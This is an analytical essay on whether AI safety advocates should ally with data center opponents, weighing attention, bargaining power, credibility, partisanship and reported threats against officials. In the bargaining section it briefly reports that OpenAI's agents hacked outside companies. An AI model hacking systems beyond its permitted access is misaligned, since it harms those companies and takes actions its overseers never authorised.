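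Democrats and Republicans differ somewhat more on AI regulation than on local data centers. In Annenberg's summer survey, the gap was 22 points on regulation and 15 on data centers. Even so, 58% of Republicans wanted more AI regulation, slightly more than the 54% who opposed a data center in their area.

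## What AI safety advocates could gain by joining

Many people who oppose data centers would probably support rules for AI models, but few of them ask for such rules unprompted. People who favor an alliance think AI safety advocates could change that by joining local fights. They also hope an alliance would give safety advocates leverage over AI companies, access to organizers who know how to run mass protests, and a chance to add rules on frontier models to local bans. Few safety organizations have tried any of this. The main exception is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research and lobbying group whose staff set up the organization that later coordinated the first nationwide protests against data centers.

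### Attention

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. A public meeting about extinction is therefore unlikely to draw a crowd, but a meeting about a proposed data center can draw hundreds of people. A safety advocate who attends can talk to them about what the company plans to do with the computers.

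Some organizers against data centers also think the local fights teach people about AI. In October 2026, a group called Washington AI Resistance held 19 events in Washington State, where hundreds of people demanded a statewide moratorium. Common Dreams' *Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs* quotes an organizer saying that wherever people resist the industry, more of them learn that they can influence "the future of AI and data centers."

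Polls show little of this yet. Support for AI regulation did not grow along with opposition to data centers in Annenberg's surveys, but safety advocates had barely joined the local campaigns by then.

Schneier and Sanders worry that the focus on data centers draws attention away from everything else about AI. They suspect that AI companies are counting on this, because the companies could withstand losing a good share of their data center proposals. Schneier and Sanders think the companies also want the enterprise software market, which is about twice as large as American companies' spending on data centers in 2026, and many other markets. They also think the building boom could be brief, because people may switch to smaller models that run on their own phones and computers.

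Safety advocates face a similar problem. A legislature that spends its session on zoning and electricity prices may never get to model testing. If the data center boom ended, the alliance would also lose the issue that united it, while frontier training could continue at a few large campuses. But safety advocates could hardly adopt the remedy Schneier and Sanders propose, since it involves talking less about superintelligence.

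### Bargaining power

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. In March 2026, just before Sanders introduced his moratorium bill, the White House released a plan for limited federal regulation of AI that would bar states from passing their own rules. Carson thought it was risky to rely heavily on that plan. "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*.

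The remark suggests a bargaining strategy. An AI company that expects to avoid both rules on its models and a halt to construction has good reason to fight the rules. If a halt starts to look likely, accepting the rules to avoid it becomes the cheaper option. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW data center about $550 million. Testing a model before release would probably cost far less, unless approval took many months.

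However, companies that fear Sanders might support the weakest federal law that would calm voters. That law could resemble the White House plan, and safety advocates would then lose the state laws they already have.

Safety advocates also can't call off the opposition. If a company agrees to test its models, the residents of a town like Warrenton still have a noisy building to fight. The company would do better to bargain with the residents directly. Seven companies did something similar in March when they promised to pay for their own power. Congress is a better place to trade safety rules for permission to build, because it could regulate models and lift a moratorium in the same law. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is designed to force that trade, but it is unlikely to pass soon.

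The strategy suits advocates who want rules on models, because they could let construction resume once they had those rules. But advocates who want fewer data centers in order to slow AI down would have to give up the limits they wanted. Carson's group has received $20 million from Anthropic, which is short of computing capacity, so the group is unlikely to campaign for a halt. He was using the moratorium as a warning, which he could do without cooperating with its supporters.

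Public pressure may already have produced some promises about AI itself. In the fall of 2026, technology executives went to the White House and promised to regulate themselves. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* dismisses the promises as worthless because they are voluntary. The promises are also hard to attribute to data center opponents, because OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies that summer and safety was in the news for reasons unrelated to data centers.

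### Organizers and voters

AI safety groups have researchers and donors, but few people who can fill a street. Humans First was an attempt to fix that. Joe Allen, an editor on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, met the leaders of CAIS in 2025 and began discussing a popular movement with them that summer, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. In January 2026 two CAIS staff members incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS gave it a loan. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder has also given CAIS more than $10.5 million.)

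The group had a left wing and a right wing at first, and Amy Kremer ran the right. She had led Tea Party groups since 2009 and helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organizer who now works on AI safety, recommended her to CAIS because she knew how to get ordinary people to turn out.

NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a Humans First meeting in March that drew about 75 New Yorkers to a church hall, including engineers at AI companies and neighbors who wondered whether data centers would raise their electricity bills. At the time, the group was mainly campaigning for politicians to refuse money from AI companies. A month later, Humans First stopped being cross-party and became a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the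 left and the right use different language and work in completely different ways (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill includes nearly the same requirement. Organizers who disagree on most other issues could lobby both parties for it.

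Then Humans First turned to data centers, and its numbers grew sharply. In June it had rallies planned in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). On July 18 there were 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026).

Most of the growth probably came from groups that already existed. Humans First advertised a date and invited local groups to sign up. Transformer's reporter went to the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people were trying to stop a planned CoreWeave data center. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned only that day who Kremer was. None of the protesters the reporter spoke to seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. They increased the turnout for Humans First, but they had not joined a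 campaign for AI safety.

The message at the protests was also mostly about data centers. Kremer's announcement mentioned "the dangerous AI systems being built within them," but the website for the rallies listed the dangers as secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. Kremer and some of the organizers do not support blanket moratoriums like New York's, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Data Center Protests Spread Across 42 States*. They want more transparency, protection for local resources, well-paid union jobs, and penalties for developers who break their promises. A developer could meet all of those demands and still build a campus for training frontier models.

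In the fall, Humans First sent a bus more than 8,000 miles around the country, with over 35 stops in five weeks. The tour ended in San Francisco, outside the offices of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the group demanded stricter rules for both data centers and AI development, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reports. One of the group's senior advisers said there that the campaign was not against AI as such.

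Humans First therefore asks for both. But its protests are still the loosest kind of cooperation, because the people in Kenilworth never agreed to hold out for rules on AI models.

Recruiting data center opponents to the safety cause would take more work, and some would refuse. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that the AI industry's various opponents can form an effective coalition, because some dismiss warnings about existential risk as industry hype. A useful test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to count how many of the July protesters later contact a legislator about AI models.

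### Clauses on frontier models in local bans

Safety advocates could also try to add their own clauses to bans that other people are writing. One advocate has proposed asking a county commissioner who is already drafting a data center ban to add a sentence forbidding AI companies from releasing untested models in the county. This advocate doesn't consider a data center moratorium good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in exchange for some influence over it.

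The commissioner would probably object that this is a matter for the state. The advocate wants the clause anyway, because a legal fight over it would make people think about what an untested model is. A statewide ballot measure could do the same on a larger scale, since even a failed measure exposes many voters to its wording.

A model-testing clause in a local data center ban might attract publicity, but it almost certainly wouldn't work as law. A company releases the same model everywhere, and a county has no practical way to keep it out. Developers already sue over local moratoriums, and the clause would give them another reason to. If a court delayed the whole ban while it considered the clause, residents who had spent months fighting a noisy data center would have good reason to feel used. California also limits each ballot initiative to one subject, and an opponent could argue that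 land use and model testing are separate subjects.

A state legislature has much more power over both subjects. A clause in a state moratorium would therefore be more likely to survive, unless Congress barred states from regulating AI. Either way, the residents and the safety advocates would have to agree on one text, so these would be joint demands. No town or county seems to have adopted such a clause.

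### Arguments from outside AI safety

Some critics of the AI industry who are not part of the safety movement also value data center fights mainly for their indirect effects. In *Data Center Activism as a Strategic Lever Against AI Expansion*, Karpf writes that the energy use of data centers would not be among his ten biggest concerns about AI, but he supports the campaigns as a "bankshot," a billiards shot that bounces off the side of the table to reach its target. He sees local fights as an imperfect outlet for a much broader backlash against AI, but thinks they could still upset the status quo.

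That is enough for someone who wants the industry to have less power in general, but AI safety advocates need a more specific result. A backlash could lead to higher taxes on AI companies, limits on chatbots for children or protection for artists, without leading to any testing of frontier models.

In *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*, Taylor and Levin say they think the movement is about whether ordinary people have a say in fundamental decisions, and they reject the charge that the residents are only protecting their own backyards. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor calls data centers an "industry chokepoint" that lets local campaigns raise questions about who governs AI. Safety advocates can agree with much of this. Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy at CAIS, gave Transformer a similar reason for liking Humans First, saying he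 did not want an elite to make all the decisions.

But democratic control does not guarantee caution. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the data center. A safety advocate who wants AI to slow down would have lost that vote, while Taylor and Levin would have to respect the process even if they regretted the result.

Writers on the left also disagree about moratoriums. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left" and predicts that it would concentrate wealth further. A moratorium could do this by limiting new competition for companies that already own data centers. The article calls for democratic oversight of AI development, which is closer to what many safety advocates want than a construction ban is.

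Jacobin has since published the opposite view in *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026), which argues that both parties depend too much on technology companies' money to lead the movement, and that socialists could use the movement to win public ownership of electricity. Safety advocates who joined such a campaign would be supporting a demand that has nothing to do with AI models.

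### What safety organizations have done so far

The Future of Life Institute has worked with many kinds of partners, but not especially with data center opponents. In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans, including union representatives, religious leaders, progressive organizers and Trump supporters. Many didn't know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy, which relays reporting by The Verge. The institute later released the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters include Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. The declaration is a clear example of joint demands, but the principles that news reports mention, such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, concern AI rather than data centers.

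In February the Future of Life Institute started a campaign for AI regulation in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with at least six figures for each state. Its stated aims are to protect residents' safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Maine and North Carolina have both had major fights over data center moratoriums, so the institute could easily find allies there if it wanted them.

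The closest thing to a joint bill is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium. The text published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes two open letters that the institute organized, but the quotations don't show that the institute helped with the bill or supports it.

PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign against the development of superintelligence, may have publicly endorsed or rejected data center moratoriums, but any such statements are hard to find. Labor organizations have been much clearer. The American Association of University Professors announced that it had joined a national nurses' union in endorsing the federal bill. More than 520 organizations asked Congress for a moratorium in June, and none of the signers named in Food & Water Watch's announcement was an AI safety organization.

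Some data center opponents have moved toward safety advocates instead. The Common Dreams article that dismissed the executives' promises came from a partner organization of Food & Water Watch. It urges Democrats to support both a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence. It cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities, and 79% of all voters considered safety more important than innovation in AI. The two demands would form a joint platform if a safety organization agreed to campaign for both.

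## What joining could cost AI safety advocates

A safety organization that joined data center opponents could lose credibility, make it easier for politicians to avoid making rules for AI models, alienate Republicans and confuse people about what AI can do. It might also have to answer for threats against officials and respond to accusations about the movement's funding. These risks depend heavily on what the organization joins. Testifying for a county's right to refuse a data center is much less risky than campaigning for the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.

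Masley makes the fullest case against joining. He thinks the backlash against data centers is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety, though he calls his opinions "not-super-confident."

### Credibility

If safety advocates repeat false water statistics to please residents, people will have less reason to believe their warnings about catastrophe. People can't look up whether AI will escape human control, so they judge that warning partly by whether the person giving it is honest about simpler things they can check, such as how much water a chatbot uses.

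Masley adds that safety advocates have to be especially careful because their beliefs are so extreme. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could easily excuse a false statistic if it helped slow AI down. Willison predicted in 2025 that some people would defend misleading claims about AI's environmental impact because those claims discourage its use. Masley also expects bad statistics to attract people who don't check what they hear, which is a serious weakness in a movement that has to make judgments under great uncertainty.

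Masley's evidence is mostly personal. At a discussion of effective altruism, a movement many safety advocates belong to, a panelist asked whether it was "just hopping on the AI bandwagon." Masley had worried about AI since 2016, and he found it painful that people now took his concern for part of the general anger at ChatGPT.

No study seems to have tested whether a false claim about water makes people doubt a later warning about catastrophe. But a mistake can become what people remember about a book. A Carnegie Endowment podcast says a bestselling book overestimated AI's water use a thousandfold. If this refers to Hao's error about Cerrillos, the podcast exaggerates it, because Hao's figure was for one proposed data center, not AI as a whole.

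Safety advocates can avoid most of this harm by joining without saying anything false. They can support a bill, or residents' right to vote on a project, and stick to accurate complaints, such as the one about turbines without air permits in Southaven. Masley himself knows of no safety group that spreads the bad statistics. This approach works best when a group controls the text it signs. It is less reliable at a rally, where a safety advocate may speak in front of a banner with a bad statistic about chatbots and bottled water.

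Advocates also can't honestly repeat all of Masley's claims. He calls residents "blatantly, consistently mistaken" about how data centers affect them, and thinks they would usually accept data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. An advocate who said this in New Jersey, where capacity prices have raised household bills, would lose trust too.

### Substitution

Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of the AI industry to prevent catastrophes and one who wants to ban data centers. He fears that voters would see the second as tougher on AI. A politician could then back a moratorium, take credit for acting on AI and treat a separate bill regulating models as unnecessary. He says he is really unsure about this argument.

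This argument assumes that voters see data centers and AI models as one issue, that one law would satisfy them, and that the politician would otherwise have supported rules on models. The last assumption looks the weakest, because a senator who backs a data center moratorium to lower electricity bills may never have intended to vote for model testing.

A legislature can also pass both data center limits and AI safety rules, and some politicians have worked on both. Bernie Sanders has introduced a data center moratorium bill and a bill to halt AI training, and Josh Hawley has asked for a moratorium and investigated OpenAI. New York had a law on frontier AI safety before Governor Hochul ordered her moratorium. But neither Maine's vetoed bill nor Senator Warnock's plan for Georgia contained rules on AI models.

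Sanders and Hawley care unusually strongly about AI, so they are poor evidence about ordinary legislators. The cosponsors of the two House bills are slightly better evidence. The moratorium bill had 14 cosponsors about two months after Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. The training halt bill, though far more radical, had 12 by November, about two months after Sanders introduced the Senate version. If a moratorium were enough for most of these politicians, the training halt should have attracted fewer cosponsors than it did. These numbers are tiny, though, and a list of who signed both bills would be more informative.

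There is no clear sign that opposition to data centers has replaced public support for AI regulation, which held steady as the opposition rose. But most places had no moratorium on data centers yet, so few voters had a reason to feel that the government had dealt with AI.

### Party identity

Even if all 56 Democrats in the next Senate support a law on AI models, it will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and 11 to override a veto by President Trump. Safety advocates therefore need to avoid making their cause a Democratic one.

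Nat Purser, writing in Asterisk, warns that a progressive-led moratorium could do that. She calls the federal bill's conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks such a bill matters mostly for the message it sends. She doesn't claim to know how Republicans will react. The bill could also push them to think harder about AI rules instead of going along with the Trump administration.

Another safety advocate, writing before Sanders introduced the bill, expected its opponents to dismiss later safety rules as left-wing environmentalism under another name. The advocate hoped the bill would fail after making a pause acceptable to discuss.

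Purser argues that the bill is mainly about opposition to local construction. She cites a February statement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, which begins with land, water and electricity costs. A reader objected that the office's March announcement opens with "the safety of humanity". Purser replied that she chose the earlier statement deliberately because it showed what Sanders emphasized to the public. But the February statement is weak evidence, because Sanders was responding to Denver's moratorium, which Purser herself attributes to concerns about land use and electricity.

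One reply to the argument about party is that Republicans oppose data centers too. Mother Jones (2026) reports that lawmakers have proposed moratoriums even in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wyoming. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) describes a group of women in Loudoun County, Virginia, some but not all of them Democrats, who are fighting a data center with eight gas turbines. It also describes a split among the county's Democrats. Juli Briskman, who wants to slow construction, is running against the board's chair, Phyllis Randall, who values the tax revenue.

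A Republican who opposes nearby turbines does not necessarily support federal review of AI products, let alone a bill by Ocasio-Cortez. The conservative group Humans First seems to understand this, since it rejects a national moratorium but defends each community's right to protect itself.

Humans First has drawn suspicion from both the right and the left. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets have disowned the group and that it has been accused of being a front for the left. People with anti-Trump signs had come to its protests, and Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, accuses it of using a leftist network to organize the protests. Before the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, some progressives wrote to an organizer that they feared the group stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights, Transformer reports.

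Opposition to data centers may also become more partisan. Spotlight PA suggests the issue could be in a "pre-partisan phase," and Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) compares it to the last decade's fights over pipelines and fracking. A safety group that joined while the movement had support from both parties could later end up on one side of a partisan dispute.

### Contradictory messages

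Some data center opponents call AI useless, while safety advocates warn that it could become dangerously capable. An audience that hears both claims from the same coalition has reason to doubt them.

Masley thinks false environmental claims encourage the first view, because it is hard to believe both that a prompt is a terrible waste and that it does something powerful. He kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they thought it was "so bad for the environment," and so had never seen how fast the models were improving. He considers that improvement the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously.

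Most opponents are probably not like this, since heavy users of AI oppose local data centers almost as much as everyone else. Kasey Hatch, who lives near the gas-powered site in Loudoun County and shares her neighbors' concerns, uses AI in her job at a bank.

The charge that AI is useless also covers several different claims. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* argues that companies are building for demand that nobody has demonstrated. It cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain & Company that the build-out needs $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to be profitable. A safety advocate could accept that argument, because investors can lose money on a dangerous technology. But she can't accept the claim that AI models will never be able to do much.

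The disagreement would be easier to see if a safety advocate and a skeptic who thinks AI is mostly hype wrote a joint leaflet for the neighbors of a proposed data center campus.

| Line on the leaflet | Skeptic | Safety advocate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must say who it is and what it will use the campus for. | Signs | Signs |
| The developer must pay for the new power lines. | Signs | Signs |
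| AI companies must pass government tests before they release a product. | Signs | Signs |
| AI doesn't work, and nobody needs this campus. | Signs | Refuses |
| Models trained here could escape human control. | Refuses | Signs |
| Every chatbot answer uses a bottle of water. | May sign | Refuses |

The first three lines make a reasonable leaflet, but the signers would want different tests. The skeptic would test for wrong answers and discrimination, and the safety advocate would test for dangers involving weapons and loss of control. One law could cover all of these, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill mentions both civil rights and the future of humanity. But the two signers disagree about why the tests are urgent, so they can't give a reason in the leaflet.

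This omission matters a great deal to advocates who joined the campaign to teach people about the risks of AI, but little to those who only need support for a law.

### Threats against officials

In April 2026, someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No Data Centers." Gibson said the attack had endangered his child, according to CBS News. Police have arrested nobody for the shooting, according to Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

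Threats are much more common than attacks. CNN found that police in dozens of communities had answered more than 100 calls related to data centers in a year, according to Ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. About 70 cases involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks, and almost none led to violence.

The most serious case is an alleged plot to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House in June with explosive drones and guns. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that five people face charges of conspiracy to commit murder and that the group's grievances included data centers. The Soufan Center (2026), which researches security threats, says the group was concerned about how much water data centers use.

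Several dozen threats don't make a movement of more than 800 groups violent. But safety advocates have a particular reason to be careful, because telling an angry meeting that a data center could contribute to human extinction gives anyone considering violence a stronger justification than noise or high bills do.

False rumors make this worse. Officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, received messages that called them traitors and said someone should dismember them. The officials say the township had no data center in development and already had a moratorium.

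Peaceful campaigners may also attract police attention. The Intercept (2026), which obtained a report from a Philadelphia intelligence center, describes growing evidence that counterterrorism officials are watching critics of data centers. A safety group can condemn threats and choose its partners carefully, but it can't control who else joins the campaign.

### Accusations about foreign money

Some of the industry's defenders claim that foreign money drives the opposition. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke in May of "foreign-sourced dark money." Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that wealthy investors blamed China but could not link local opponents to it.

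There is some evidence of foreign influence. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write attacks on American data centers, and said the users probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. It said they had exploited existing disputes, and it did not describe ordinary opposition as foreign-directed.

In September, two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service to investigate nonprofits they consider linked to China. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) says their letter cites a Bitcoin Policy Institute report that ties the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 campaigns in 14 states. Even if all these ties are real, they account for a small part of the movement. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), Masley accepts that a billionaire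 sympathetic to the Chinese government funds fringe groups and that these groups have blocked data centers in one or two places, but he considers the evidence of a significant Chinese effect weak.

The Daily Wire reports another claim, from the American Energy Institute, that more than $39 million in foreign funding is going to groups that fight data centers and energy projects. The recipients include the Sierra Club and 350.org, which campaign on many other issues, so the total is a poor measure of how much went to data center fights. Brookings objects that accusations about Chinese propaganda overlook the public's genuine concern about electricity, water and the environment. Boing Boing reports that some conservatives even oppose data centers partly because they fear Chinese infiltration of American technology.

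True stories about funding, such as the Center for AI Safety's loan to Humans First, could embarrass safety groups more than these claims do. The Washington Examiner has already asked whether Amy Kremer is the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists started. Neighbors who learn about such funding from a newspaper may feel used. A safety group could avoid much of the damage by telling them at the first meeting who is paying.

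### Masley's exception

Masley makes one exception, for a national moratorium with strict export controls. Without that, he expects the backlash to have all of its downsides and almost none of its possible benefits.

The federal bill includes export controls, and a reader commenting on Purser's essay in Asterisk complained that she had not dealt with them properly. The reader argued that these controls make the bill "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering." Purser agreed, and accepted that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it could pass. But she did not want the US to use its temporary lead in chips to press American labor and environmental priorities on other countries. The reader replied that the bill lists AI safety first among the protections those countries would need.

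For an advocate who shares Masley's view, the likelihood of a national halt matters less than how much her support would raise it. If safety groups couldn't change whether Congress passed the bill, they would take on the drawbacks of joining without making a halt more likely.

### Options short of joining

Masley wants safety advocates to talk to opponents as they would to intelligent friends who are wrong about one question. If a resident says at a hearing that every chatbot answer uses a bottle of water, an advocate can reply that a short answer uses far less, but that the site's total water use is still worth asking about. She can add that she also wants to know whether the company will train frontier models there. The resident may be annoyed, but the advocate has not endorsed a false claim or promised to fight the project.

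A safety group could also support a single demand, such as disclosure. In Tyrone Township, the anger began after officials refused to say whether they had signed nondisclosure agreements. The township supervisor later admitted that they could have answered no. A rule requiring developers to state what a campus is for would address residents' complaints about secrecy and help a safety agency find where companies train frontier models. Humans First also wants more transparency, so such a rule might attract conservative support.

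Purser would rather regulate the technology directly. She suggests chip export controls that don't depend on a moratorium, protection for workers who report dangers, and a federal AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models. A safety group could ask every politician who backs a moratorium to support one of these measures as well, which would make it harder to treat the moratorium as a substitute for them.

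Construction unions are another possible partner, but a safety group that campaigned for a moratorium would probably alienate them. A steamfitters' union has warned politicians that they could lose its support if they oppose data centers, according to RedState. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public anger at AI puts the unions that build data centers in a good position to make demands of AI companies about safety, jobs and profits. A safety group that took no position on construction could ask these unions to include model testing in their demands.
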